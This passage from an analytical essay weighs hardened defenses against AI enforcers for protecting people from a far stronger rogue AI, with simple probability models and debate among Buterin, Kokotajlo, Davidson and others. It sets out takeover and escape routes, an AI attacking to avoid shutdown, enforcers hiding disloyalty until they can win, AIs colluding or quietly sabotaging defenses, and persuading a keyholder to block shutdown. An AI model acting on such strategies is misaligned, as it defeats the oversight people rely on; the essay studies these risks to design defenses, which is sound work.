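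An exponent well above 1 seems plausible when one AI hunts another, because an enforcer that loses the early exchanges may lose its own servers and have less to fight with. But this is a guess, since nobody has measured the exponent for such a fight. A contest between two forces may not be the right model for much of hardening.

The attacker's payoff from peace is another weak spot. Nakao treats it as fixed, but an enforcer can lower it by accident. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, considers an AI that earns a steady reward but has a 1 percent chance of being shut down at each step, even if it behaves. It values each step's reward 1 percent less than the previous step's. The AI can expect about 50 steps' worth of reward if it stays peaceful, and 99 if it seizes control and removes the risk, minus whatever it loses in the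 takeover. It therefore gains by attacking unless it would lose more than about 49. With no risk of shutdown, peace would be worth 100 and the AI would have no reason to attack.

An enforcer that often deletes innocent AIs by mistake would create this kind of risk. Deterrence requires making violators worse off without making well-behaved AIs feel much less safe. Saklakov also assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If an attempt succeeded only half the time and failure meant shutdown, the AI could expect at most 49.5 from trying, slightly less than it gets from peace. So stronger defenses could keep this AI peaceful, whereas a higher risk of shutdown would push it to attack.

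### Third parties and attackers who adapt

Nakao warns that his model covers only two sides and may not apply where others can become allies or bystanders. This is a serious limitation if there are several powerful AIs. Suppose people have a defensive strength of 1 against an attacker of strength 2, and a third party of strength 1 can join either side or stay out. If it stays out, the defense holds with probability 0.11. If it joins the people, that rises to 0.50, and if it joins the attacker, it falls to 0.04. A third party could also help people without fighting for them, because an AI might hold back from attacking if the fight would leave it exposed to a rival.

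AIs may also learn from the punishment of others. In one version of the purchasing experiment by Okamoto and colleagues, with the small fine in place, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast obeyed the rule 8 percent of the time, but 92 percent of the time after hearing that a similar company had been fined. A single visible penalty could therefore achieve more than Nakao's formula allows, at least with AIs that respond to penalties.

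Real attackers can also change their methods. In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) compare the AI incidents of 2026 with theories from criminology. In each of the three groups of incidents they examine most closely, an agent whose permitted route to its goal was blocked substituted one of its own. Displacement, the criminologists' term for an attacker's move to another target or method, reduces the value of hardening. A defender who raises the strength of one wall from 0.5 to 0.9 gains nothing against an attacker that can walk around to another wall still at 0.5.

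Punishment has a similar problem, because attackers can learn to hide. Lemieux and Abouzeid point to experiments in which penalizing AI models for what they wrote in their visible reasoning made that reasoning less useful to monitors. In the incidents they study, they find no counterpart to classical deterrence, in which fear of punishment keeps people from offending at all. That is weak evidence against deterrence, because a list of incidents leaves out every case in which an AI held back.

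An attacker can also wait. With k at 3, an AI that is evenly matched with the defender today has a 50 percent chance of winning. If it expects to be twice as strong as the defender in six months, it can wait for an 89 percent chance. Deterrence that works now may therefore only delay the attack. An AI that expects its developer to replace it next month may instead attack at poor odds, because its chances will never be better.

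Over a longer conflict, the attacker may also start to use punishment. *Denial and punishment in war* (Nakao, 2022) models a war as a series of battles in which each side chooses whether to strike the enemy's forces (denial) or its civilians (punishment). Denial largely determines who wins, while punishment can affect how long the war lasts. In one possible outcome, a side that has won an early battle turns to punishing the loser, who gives in. This strategy would suit a rogue AI that had already defeated the enforcers, because it could threaten people's families and cities.

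## Whether hardening outlasts enforcement against a far stronger attacker

An AI enforcer that is far less capable than a rogue AI will probably lose to it, but an air filter can protect people without defeating the attacker. The argument that hardening lasts longer builds on this difference with three claims: some obstacles stop an attacker however intelligent it is, a breach in one place doesn't bring down everything else, and an AI won't risk an attack that is likely to fail, even partly. Each claim is true of only some attacks.

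### Limits that intelligence can't remove

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater (2025) propose building defenses on limits from computation, information theory and physics, which would bind even a superintelligence. They offer this as a hypothesis and don't promise perfect protection. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message that an AI called AIvan wants to read. Whenever AIvan gains an ability, Alice and Bob add a defense. They move their keys offline, shield their equipment with metal to block radio signals, and adopt encryption that should resist quantum computers. By the time AIvan can invent new physics, they are using a one-time pad.

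A one-time pad is a random key as long as the message, which Alice and Bob share in advance and use only once. To send HOLD, Alice moves each letter forward in the alphabet by the amount the matching key letter gives, where A means no places, B means one, and so on. With the key XMCK, she gets EANN. If AIvan intercepts EANN and tries every key, XMCK gives HOLD, but ZSWJ gives FIRE, and other keys give every other four-letter word. Since all the keys were equally likely, AIvan learns only the length of the message, and being cleverer wouldn't help.

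Most encryption relies instead on the amount of work an attacker would have to do. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that effective compute, which combines spending on chips, better chips and more efficient programs, grows about tenfold a year, or 10 billion times in ten years. Even if all of that growth went into guessing keys, making the key 34 bits longer would cancel it and add almost no work for the key's owner. But longer keys protect only against guessing. Nobody has proved that everyday ciphers have no shortcut, and a clever attacker may find one, as Claude did with HAWK. The paper also mentions that AIs have produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that the work needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with their size. A defense that relies on a problem being hard fails if someone discovers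 an easier way to solve it, and a far stronger attacker is the most likely to do so.

Physical limits are more dependable. A program can't travel over a network connection that doesn't exist, and anything that requires factories takes time and materials. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that more computing power greatly improves performance on well-structured problems such as coding and chess, but extra reasoning brings diminishing returns in societies, markets and ecosystems. If so, a superintelligent AI would have a larger advantage in hacking than in running a war.

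Chaos is one reason for the diminishing returns. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explains that in a chaotic system, tiny uncertainties grow until they ruin the forecast, and even an arbitrarily intelligent forecaster can't eliminate them all. If errors double every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely gives only about ten more days of good forecasts. One reply in the essay's LessWrong discussion, *superintelligence is not omniscience*, is that a superintelligence would choose plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things. That seems right, since an AI that releases a virus in fifty airports doesn't need to know who will sit next to whom. But such a plan probably needs a wider margin for error, with more virus or more drones, which gives defenders more to notice.

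A more practical objection is that human attackers have already beaten several safeguards of this kind. Stuxnet reached Iranian computers that had no internet connection, probably on a USB drive. Metal shielding is useless if someone can talk a guard into propping the door open. Limiting how fast data can leave a building would slow down an AI trying to copy itself out, since a terabyte takes more than 11 days at one megabyte per second. But a 256-bit key is only 32 bytes and would fit in a text message. These attacks get around physical limits by exploiting people and procedures, and a superintelligent AI would presumably be very good at that.

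Vermeer and Heitzenrater want dangerous actions to require several people's agreement, because they think persuasion is never certain and each attempt might expose the attacker. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, ran an experiment in which he played an AI trying to persuade human gatekeepers to release it. He often succeeded, but some gatekeepers refused. If an AI must persuade five people and has an even chance with each, it succeeds about 3 percent of the time. With a 90 percent chance for each person, it succeeds 59 percent of the time. These figures assume that the five decide independently, which they wouldn't if the AI could forge an order from their boss.

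The AI's chance of success depends heavily on how many keyholders the rule requires. Organizations often let any three out of five act, in case someone loses a key or is on holiday. If the AI has an even chance of persuading each person, it then succeeds half the time, compared with 3 percent when all five must agree. But if all five must agree to an emergency shutdown, the AI can block it by persuading just one of them, which it would do 97 percent of the time. It would be safer to require everyone's consent to release a dangerous system and only one person's to switch it off.

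New science could make some of these precautions irrelevant. Medieval knights who locked up their horses and swords would still have had no protection against a nuclear bomb. The proof behind the one-time pad doesn't depend on physics, so no discovery in physics can refute it, but such a discovery might let AIvan read the pad through a wall. The pad also only keeps a message secret, so AIvan could still cut the line or kill Bob.

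The limits are real, but they protect only particular things, such as a message or the air in a room, and not a whole society. Enforcers have even less to rely on, because no known limit guarantees that a weaker AI can catch a stronger one. Vermeer's study, which covered hunter/killer AI, concluded that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably against a rogue AI that has already spread around the world.

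### Whether one breach is enough

On the most pessimistic view, even a perfect defense in one domain is useless if an attacker can take over by winning in another, such as biology or hacking. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin argued that strong domains can compensate for weak ones. He pointed out that cannons defeated castles, but that it isn't clear warfare as a whole favors attackers more now than it did a thousand years ago. He didn't explain how secure software would help against a plague. Nuclear weapons are also a difficult case for his argument, because cities have almost no physical defense against them and rely mainly on the threat of retaliation.

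Whether strong domains can compensate for weak ones depends on how many steps the attack takes. An AI that already runs a well-equipped laboratory and can release a germ that kills nearly everyone needs only one step, so bug-free software and a sturdy power grid won't save the victims. If the AI can choose between attacks, only the weakest domain matters. An AI with a 1 percent chance of succeeding by hacking, 5 percent by seizing weapons and 40 percent by disease will choose disease, so making computers flawless leaves its chance at 40 percent.

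An AI without a laboratory needs more steps. It might have to hack a DNA supplier, get its order past the screening, pay someone to do the lab work, release the germ in many cities, and then rely on it to spread. Say it has a 90 percent chance of succeeding at each of the first four steps, but clean air and masks cut its chance at the last to 10 percent. The attack succeeds less than 7 percent of the time, even though four of the five defenses are poor. Buterin is right in this case, because one strong domain makes up for several weak ones.

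A far stronger attacker is more likely to succeed at every step. In a five-step attack, as with persuading five people, raising the chance of success at each step from 50 to 90 percent raises the overall chance from 3 to 59 percent. At 99 percent per step, it reaches 95 percent. So a long series of mediocre obstacles can stop a moderately capable AI but hardly slows a superintelligent one. Keeping the overall chance low requires a step that stays difficult however capable the attacker becomes, and physical limits are most valuable when they provide one. Because the attacker may find a route that skips that step, defenders should prefer to harden steps that many routes share, such as the need for human hands in a laboratory.

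Strong domains can also compensate by reducing the damage an attack does. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that most deaths in a serious nuclear war would come from the collapse of supply chains rather than from explosions or radiation. He wants homes and villages to have their own solar power and be able to grow more of their own food. Many more people would then survive the winter after a nuclear attack, even though these measures can't stop a missile. The same solar panels and local food would help after a cyberattack or during a plague.

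An attacker can respond by attacking in several ways at once. Viliam, a commenter in the discussion that Kokotajlo started, imagined an AI that first makes preparing for disasters unfashionable and keeps a list of everyone who buys filters anyway. It then releases a virus, poisons the drinking water and sends out drones, all at the same time. If each of the three attacks independently spares 30 percent of people, 2.7 percent survive all three, which is still more than 200 million people. But an AI with such a list would target the people who had prepared, so fewer would survive.

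### What a partly failed attack would cost

Buterin's claim that a partly failed attack would deter a powerful AI can be put as a formula. Let W be what the AI gets from complete victory, F what it gets from an attack that partly fails, and N what it gets from not attacking. It attacks if its chance of complete victory is greater than

(N − F) / (W − F)

If the AI values complete victory at 100, peace at 80 and failure at 0, it does better by attacking only when its chance of victory is above 80 percent. If a failed attack would still leave it with 60, that threshold falls to 50 percent. If a failed attack would leave it with 85, attacking is better than peace whatever the odds. An AI that expects its developer to delete it soon might value peace at only 5, and if it values failure at 0, it would attack with any chance above 5 percent.

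All this depends on Buterin's three conditions: local control of physical security, defenses that the leading AI can't hack all at once, and an information supply it doesn't control.

He thinks the first could go either way. Some countries have centralized police forces and others have local ones, and governments could "get lazy and all depend on Palantir", an American data company, or choose a mixture of local and open-source technology. Lukas Finnveden doubted that local police AIs could resist the national military's AIs. He suggested that the military could buy AIs from several companies, so that different units ran different systems. Kokotajlo agreed that a country could do this, but in his scenario it wouldn't, because doing so would slow it down in its race with China and its leaders would already trust the AI.

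The second condition is easier to meet than it looks if the defenses really differ. Suppose 50 countries and cities have independent defenses, and a superintelligent AI has a 90 percent chance of hacking each one. Its chance of hacking all 50 is about 0.5 percent. If they all buy the same system instead, and the AI has a 50 percent chance of finding a class break (a way to hack every copy of the system), its chance of hacking all 50 is at least 50 percent.

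But even with independent defenses, about 45 of the 50 fall, and this is the weak point in Buterin's argument. Kokotajlo accepts that the three conditions could prevent a sudden total victory, but he doesn't accept that they could keep the AI from winning the war. Even if France had a power grid and a network that no superintelligence could hack, it would still have to beat an army of robots and drones from American and Chinese factories. In the formula, complete victory on the first attempt is unlikely, but F is high because the AI can finish off the survivors later. An AI might not even want a clean victory, since it could kill 1 percent of the population and threaten the rest until they obeyed.

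The third condition depends partly on AI helpers. Buterin wants people to get their information from many separate sources and to have their own AIs that are loyal to them. He mentions a Taiwanese app, Message Checker, which scans messages on the user's phone. He argues that nobody should have to face a superintelligent persuader alone when a slightly less intelligent AI could analyze its claims for them. He thinks it might be enough to equip politicians, civil servants and some company staff, which is more realistic in a short time than equipping everyone.

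Kokotajlo replied that nobody could supply the analyzer. In his scenario, the only company with comparable AI is Chinese and has a misaligned AI of its own, and American leaders wouldn't trust its products anyway. This seriously weakens the argument that hardening outlasts enforcement, because the analyzer has to keep up with the persuader much as an enforcer has to keep up with a violator.

The risk of a partly failed attack, then, deters an AI that has a lot to lose and can't easily try again. That could describe an AI in the early stages of gaining power, which still needs people to run its power plants, but not one that already owns most of the world's factories. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, the philosopher Carlsmith makes a more modest claim, that blocking an AI's options only partly can still help, because making a takeover harder can change even a superintelligence's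 incentives.

### Attacks nobody foresaw

One clear advantage of enforcers over hardening is that they can respond to an attack nobody expected. Someone has to decide in advance what a wall or a filter will block, whereas a guard who sees a burglar coming through the roof can go up there.

This matters more as the attacker becomes more capable. Carlsmith describes "superhuman strategies", which people couldn't have thought of beforehand or wouldn't recognize as dangerous as they happened. He expects that blocking all of them would require superhuman help, though not necessarily from the AI being restrained. In the LessWrong discussion, abramdemski similarly objected to Buterin's method of going through the attacks in *AI 2027* and finding an answer to each, because a superintelligence would probably have a better plan than any its critics could list.

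However, an outmatched enforcer loses much of this advantage. To respond to a surprise, it has to notice the attack, understand it and find an answer in time, and a superintelligent attacker would choose one that the enforcer is bad at understanding. A weak chess player can react to any move but still loses to a grandmaster, often without knowing which move was the mistake.

The enforcer keeps some of its advantage when the attack has obvious effects or a simple response is available. If it can cut the power to a data center, it doesn't need to understand how an AI got in. It may also have far more computing power than a fugitive AI, and several weaker AIs could work together. Carlsmith notes that even a superintelligence's prospects may depend a lot on how it compares with the combined defensive efforts of AIs that are weaker than it but better than humans.

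Hardening can also work against surprises if it protects what people need instead of blocking a particular method. A store of food helps whether deliveries were stopped by a virus, a hacker or something nobody has thought of. A filter removes a germ that no biologist has imagined. These measures don't help against every surprise, but they can work even if nobody understands the attack. Measures like these are the most likely to keep protecting people when both the designers and the enforcers are badly outmatched.

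Hardened defenses such as filters, food stocks and software proofs also don't require the best AI. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year, so a task that costs $1 billion today would cost no more than about $250,000 in six years. Old models would become cheap enough to help nearly everyone design filters, plan food stocks or write proofs about software. A correct proof written by an old model still holds when a newer model attacks the software. But Genewein and colleagues say that contests with an opponent may require the newest models. Enforcement is such a contest, and so is searching for bugs before an attacker finds them.

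Kokotajlo would prefer to keep the most powerful AIs on people's side. This would be better than either kind of protection, since the enforcers would then be stronger than the violators. But people would still have to choose which protection to rely on if this failed, because any enforcers would then be weaker than the AI they had to stop. Buterin objects that concentrating power in one supposedly aligned AI could remove the countermeasures people would need if it turned out to be misaligned.

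Both men reject the idea that one dominant AI is the only way forward. Kokotajlo thinks offense generally beats defense in AI, and he wants countries to govern AI development together. This arrangement would be a single authority only in the sense that the UN Security Council is one.

### Defenses that arrive late

Even if Buterin's defenses are possible, they may not exist when people need them. Yudkowsky raised this in the discussion, though he hadn't yet read Buterin's essay. If defensive AI naturally stays ahead of destructive AI, he asked, where is the AI that can talk people out of chatbot-induced psychosis, and why did nobody build it beforehand? He added that even after Covid, governments had not shut down gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, or invested massively in defenses before the next disaster.

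Buterin's account of Covid supports this. He told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that the vaccine programs had been a huge success but had then stalled, and that everyone agreed in theory about cleaning indoor air but few were doing it. He thought many such measures would need at most $5 billion of government money and no authoritarianism. But Yudkowsky's example also counts against enforcers, because an AI that talks people out of psychosis is closer to an enforcer than to a hardened defense.

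Kokotajlo and Tom Davidson disagreed about whether a six-month lag would be fatal for the defenders. Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader even while AI was rapidly improving itself. But at least one of them would need an aligned AI, and he expects the extra work of alignment to set a company back by more than three months. Davidson, by contrast, concluded from Buterin's essay that if being somewhat behind isn't fatal, a world where only one company solves alignment is safer than it seemed, and governments have a reason not to merge all the companies into one project.

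A lag in months means little without knowing how fast AI is improving. At tenfold growth in effective compute per year, six months is a factor of about 3.2. If AI research sped this up to a hundredfold per year, six months would be a factor of 10. Putting these factors into the contest formula from Nakao's model gives a rough idea of the defender's chances:

| Growth per year | Defender's lag | Chance of holding, k = 1 | Chance of holding, k = 3 |
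|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 3 months | 36% | 15% |
| 10× | 6 months | 24% | 3% |
| 100× | 3 months | 24% | 3% |
| 100× | 6 months | 9% | 0.1% |

The table assumes that strength in a fight rises in proportion to effective compute, which nobody has shown. The table applies to enforcers, but it applies to hardening only where attacker and defender compete directly, as in the search for bugs.

For physical defenses, Davidson's point about slow construction matters more. If defenders recognize a threat L months after the attacker starts preparing and need D months to install a defense, they are in time only if

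L + D < A

where A is the number of months the attacker needs. An AI that has to build robot factories first might need 36 months. Defenders who are 6 months behind and take 24 months to install their equipment would finish with 6 months to spare. Against a virus that takes 3 months to make, they would be 27 months late, and even with no lag at all they would be 21 months late. So Davidson is probably right about slow attacks and Kokotajlo about fast ones. An AI that still depends on human workers has a reason not to kill them quickly, which favors Davidson, but it could use a fast attack to seize control without killing everyone.

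Enforcers are software, so installing them might take days, but they need to be nearly as capable as the attacker when it attacks. Filters and food stocks can still work when they are years out of date, as long as people start preparing them early enough. Buterin therefore also wants to slow AI down, preferably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware. He would rather superintelligence came in ten years than in three, and in thirty rather than ten. Kokotajlo agrees that longer timelines would leave more time to develop and install defenses.

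## If the AIs behind the protection cannot be trusted

More time helps only if someone uses it to build defenses, and AIs will probably do much of that work. An enforcer is itself an AI, and AIs may also design the filters, write the secure software and develop the vaccines. In the discussion that Kokotajlo started, abramdemski objected that Buterin's essay doesn't account for this. If the best AIs have all joined a coalition against people, they could fail to produce a defense that would block their takeover, or produce a poor version of it.

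Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, describes a similar problem on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars, people will increasingly need AI to find software flaws, detect fraud and stop intelligent drones. If one company's AI gets so far ahead that no other AI can restrain it, she writes, we might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude".

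A protective AI may be misaligned, meaning its goals conflict with those of the people it serves. It may be loyal until an attacker hijacks it, or it may join the attacker because it expects to gain. The damage depends largely on what the AI controls.

### Enforcers that change sides

Buterin warns that a powerful AI could turn a top-down defense system against people, and this warning applies to any enforcer with real power. An enforcer needs access to other people's computers, authority to shut them down and perhaps a fleet of drones. Whoever takes over the enforcer gets all of this, and people may keep obeying it for a while. By contrast, an air filter that stops working leaves people about as safe as they would have been without it.

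Suppose a country faces a 20 percent chance of catastrophe with no AI enforcer, 5 percent with a loyal one and 60 percent with a disloyal one. The enforcer makes the country safer only if its chance of being disloyal is below about 27 percent. A filter with a 27 percent chance of failing is still better than no filter, unless people take more risks because they trust it.

Some kinds of hardening are dangerous in the same way as enforcers. A vaccine goes into people's bodies, and a security update may run with full control of the machine it is supposed to protect. An attacker that tampers with either can do more harm than it could if the vaccine or update didn't exist.

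### A hijacked AI tool at Binance

In October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by using one of the company's own AI tools. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) traces the theft to June, when an engineer on Binance's wallet development team clicked a malicious ad and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program engineers use to install other programs. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the passwords, but the thieves had already learned who else worked on the wallets.

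In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job, and put him through several rounds of fake interviews. He then downloaded a coding test that contained malware, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). On October 20 the thieves used his computer and the AI tool to take over the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs withdrawals. Within four minutes they had emptied five wallets of 233 million units of XRP, a cryptocurrency. Binance tried to lock down its systems, but the thieves were still taking money nearly four hours after they began, according to *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (AsiaOne, 2026).

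Binance's *Security Incident Update* of October 30 reports no evidence that the wallets' private keys leaked. If that is right, the thieves could bypass the cryptography by giving orders to the service that used the keys. An attacker might similarly send false orders to an enforcer without changing its program.

The case is weak evidence about AI enforcers, though. People were directing the tool, and nothing suggests that it was guarding the wallets or had its own goals. (The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.) The thieves already controlled a computer inside the company, so they might have succeeded without the tool. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post that the victim's AI was the only new element. The other steps relied on familiar weaknesses, such as reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software.

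The theft does show that an AI tool inside an organization can help an intruder as well as its owner, and an enforcer would probably have much wider access than this tool had. Segal's main remedy was ordinary hardening. If engineers run unfamiliar code only on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that they delete afterwards, malware in the code can't reach their real computer, even if nobody notices it. He also pointed out that an employee who suspects a fake interviewer has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting to a job search. Companies could fix this by promising in advance not to punish anyone who reports such a mistake.

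### Whether protective AIs would join forces

A government could guard against a disloyal AI enforcer by having several enforcers watch one another. But they might conspire, as Lukas Finnveden expects misaligned superintelligences to do. Cotra thinks the AIs that run the American and Chinese militaries could cooperate against both governments even if the AIs had different goals. GideonF replied that one of the AIs might do better by siding with people.

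Whether an AI does better by helping people than by joining a takeover depends on how far it trusts them to keep their side of the deal. Suppose three equally strong AIs have a 90 percent chance of taking over together and would split the world's resources equally. Each AI's expected share is 30 percent. If one of them instead helps people in return for 80 percent of the resources, and that alliance has a 60 percent chance of winning, the AI's expected share is 48 percent, assuming people keep the deal. If it sees only an even chance that they will, its expected share drops to 24 percent and joining the takeover is the better choice. It should side with people only if the chance that they keep the deal is above 62.5 percent.

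The calculation shows why an AI might sign such a deal, but if Thane Ruthenis is right that people couldn't enforce it, the calculation doesn't explain why the AI would comply afterward.

In the same discussion, Tom Davidson argued that people are in some ways better placed than AIs to make deals, because people have courts and contracts they are committed to upholding. AIs that plan to break the law and lie their way to power have less reason to believe one another's promises, much as revolutionaries often turn on each other after they win. Finnveden answered that the AIs would try to make sure each kept some bargaining power after the takeover, rather than rely on promises. He still doubted that people would offer enough, even to prevent a takeover.

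Davidson pointed out that the payment needn't be large if an AI benefits little from having more, and that a few people could make the offer without asking everyone else. Finnveden agreed that such an AI might be happy with a big bitcoin wallet. An AI that wants only 1 percent of the world's resources could get that from either side, so it should join whichever is more likely to win and keep its promise. An AI that always wants more is much harder to buy off. Few individuals could give it legal rights that later governments wouldn't reverse.

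People could also benefit if just one AI informed on the others. If ten AIs are plotting and each has an independent 20 percent chance of telling people, the chance that at least one does is 89 percent. If the ten are so similar that they all make the same choice, that chance is only 20 percent.

An informer is useful only if people can tell whether it is honest. Finnveden expects that once AIs are capable enough, people couldn't judge which ones are misaligned, even by watching them debate each other. People would be unable to learn some of the relevant facts, and a dishonest AI could make its argument too complicated for anyone to find the mistake. Davidson thought some evidence would remain simple, such as a record of an AI trying to copy itself out of its company's computers. The plotters might avoid any plan that an informer could explain, but they would then have fewer plans to choose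 from. Informers are therefore a reasonable hope while AIs are only somewhat ahead of people, but a poor one against AIs that can plot in ways nobody understands.

### Shared mistakes

Protective AIs can also fail together without conspiring, because they make the same mistakes. abramdemski doubted that even hundreds of leading AI companies would produce AIs that differed much from one another, since their training would be so similar.

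There is good evidence that different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent if they had picked at random. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

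Some wrong answers are common across models, so models can agree on them more often than random guessing would predict. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by checking how much other models favored each wrong answer. Across 38 models and ten tests, pairs still agreed on wrong answers more than chance would predict. They also measured how similar the models' writing was by compressing their texts together, since texts with more patterns in common shrink more. The excess agreement was about half as large for the least similar pairs as for the most similar ones. A government that wants varied enforcers should therefore measure how different the models are instead of just buying from several companies.

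Overlapping errors are a particular problem when one AI checks another. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading weaker models tended to overrate them, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given that answer itself. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. The worry is that people will rely more on AI checkers just as the checkers' mistakes become more alike and harder for people to notice.

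Adding more models doesn't solve this. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 stock-trading scenarios and examined the part of each decision that the gap between price and true value didn't explain. If those unexplained parts had been independent across models, averaging enough models would have canceled nearly all of them. With the correlation the researchers measured, about half of the variance would remain no matter how many models were averaged. Having the same developer didn't significantly predict which pairs of models behaved alike, but capability did.

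Ross and colleagues then ran simulated markets in which every AI trader read the same false commentary, claiming that the displayed estimate of an asset's value was 25 to 30 percent too high. When all the ordinary traders were AIs, the gap between the price and the true value was five to seven times the baseline. With neutral commentary, the AIs had made prices more accurate. A rogue AI that could feed one false report to every enforcer might mislead them all in this way.

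*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made on 568 forecasting questions. This evidence needs more careful interpretation, because competent forecasters often err together when something unexpected happens.

Human experts' mistakes aren't fully independent either. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote a program to the same specification, and their versions failed together more often than chance would explain. Researchers recently repeated the experiment with 48 versions from AI coding agents and again found substantial overlap in the failures, according to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026). That paper is mainly about the blind spots shared by AIs that write, defend and test the same software.

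These studies measured shared mistakes, not loyalty. Two models that miss the same chemistry question may still have different goals, and nobody knows whether goals converge as errors do. But even loyal enforcers could all miss the same attack. Shared errors matter for hardening too. However, people may have years to find a mistake in a filter's design, while they may discover an enforcer's blind spot only during an attack.

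### Defenses that an AI might neglect

A misaligned AI can undermine people's defenses without building anything harmful, by doing good work on most of them and neglecting the few that would stop it. Buterin thinks that by mid-2030 in the *AI 2027* scenario, people should have wearable devices that can make and inject medicines against any infection on the spot. Kokotajlo would agree if an aligned superintelligence were competing with the misaligned ones. But if every superintelligence is misaligned, only misaligned AIs will be developing these devices, and they will sabotage them as far as this helps their plans.

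Davidson doubted that an AI could do this without giving itself away. If people caught it missing an idea it should have had, they could retrain it, perhaps removing the misalignment as well. He proposed a test in which a company asks its AI for the 50 most promising defenses and separately asks human experts for the same. A great idea that appears only on the experts' list would be some evidence of sabotage.

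How well this works depends on which ideas the AI leaves out. If it omits five defenses and the experts have a 30 percent chance of thinking of each, they have an 83 percent chance of thinking of at least one. But a clever AI would omit the ideas that people are least likely to have. If the experts have only a 5 percent chance of thinking of each, their chance of thinking of at least one falls to 23 percent.

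An honest AI will also miss things. Suppose it overlooks a good expert idea in 60 percent of such tests, and a saboteur does so in 90 percent. If a company initially thought there was a 10 percent chance of sabotage, finding an omission should raise its estimate only to about 14 percent. That might justify a closer look, but it would hardly justify shutting down the company's most valuable product.

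Kokotajlo's reply was similar. He compared the AI to OpenAI, which could be spending heavily on ways to keep AI from concentrating power in a few hands. If outside experts listed the ten best measures, OpenAI would quite possibly be taking none of them. Yet this causes no great outcry, because people disagree about what the company should do. A misaligned AI could likewise run many impressive defensive projects, and only some of the staff would conclude from the measures it left out that it was evil.

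Finnveden thought the comparison understated the staff's power. He argued that OpenAI can ignore a few nonprofits but would probably respond if the US government and nearly all of civil society demanded something. A company's employees, in his view, have that kind of power over their AI. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be true of a company where all the staff want the defenses and distrust the AI, but he had been imagining leaders who trust the AI and worry instead about competitors, terrorists and China.

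So the two sides mostly disagree about whether the people in charge would be suspicious enough to look. Davidson himself thought a company was unlikely to go to so much trouble. But his test would take few resources, and companies could start it with today's models, which would give them early lists to compare with later ones. The test works less well against an AI that picks the right projects but does them slowly or badly. An AI also can't hide defenses that people already know about, such as clean air and food stocks, although it might persuade people not to bother with them.

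### What people can check for themselves

People don't need to trust a product's maker if they can test the product. They can measure the strength and wavelength of an ultraviolet lamp's light, and count the particles in the air on each side of a filter. They can test a random sample instead of every unit. If 1 percent of a million lamps are faulty, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them.

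| Product | What people can check | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Air filter | Particles in the air before and after it | Worse units in later batches |
| Ultraviolet lamp | Strength and wavelength of the light | A hidden remote switch in the electronics |
| Software with a proof | The proof, using an independent checker | A wrong specification, or a flaw in the checker or the chip |
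| Vaccine | Infections and side effects in a trial | Delayed harm, or a germ it was designed to miss |
| Early-warning software | Whether it finds planted samples | A sequence that nobody thought to plant |
| AI enforcer | Its conduct in tests and at work | Disloyalty that it hides until it can win |

In the LessWrong discussion, Viliam imagined an AI that designs a virus and then sells filters that stop every virus except that one. Such a gap would be hard to hide in an ordinary air filter, because a test with harmless particles the size of the virus would reveal it. It would be easier to hide in a vaccine, or in software that looks for unfamiliar genetic code in sewage, since the AI could make the software ignore a particular sequence.

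A proof can be very hard to find and still easy to check. The core of a proof checker can be small enough for people to read, and several teams can each write their own. Ruthenis argued that this isn't enough, because a superintelligence would design even mathematically verifiable tools to exploit bugs in the checkers, or weaknesses in human minds that make people misunderstand what the tools do. Bugs are much harder to exploit if people use several unrelated checkers, all written before the AI existed. Misunderstanding is the more worrying problem, because a proof shows only that a tool meets its specification. People would be safest with short specifications that they wrote themselves.

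An enforcer's loyalty is much harder to check, because a disloyal AI that is waiting for its chance behaves like a loyal one. Suppose 10 percent of candidate enforcers are disloyal. If each disloyal one misbehaves in 1 percent of tests, a candidate that passes 500 tests has less than a 0.1 percent chance of being disloyal. But if the disloyal ones behave perfectly until they can win, the chance is still 10 percent after a million tests. Researchers are trying to read an AI's goals from its internal workings, but nobody can yet do this reliably enough to certify an enforcer.

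Cotra wants the law to require companies to train their AIs to obey the law and not the company, and a third party to check that the companies comply. An inspector with access to the training data and instructions might find that an AI is secretly loyal to the chief executive, even if it has behaved well. Misalignment would be harder to detect, because the developers may have tried to make the AI loyal and failed, and their records would then look much like those of a company that succeeded.

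## What hijacking, car theft and police strikes show about the two routes

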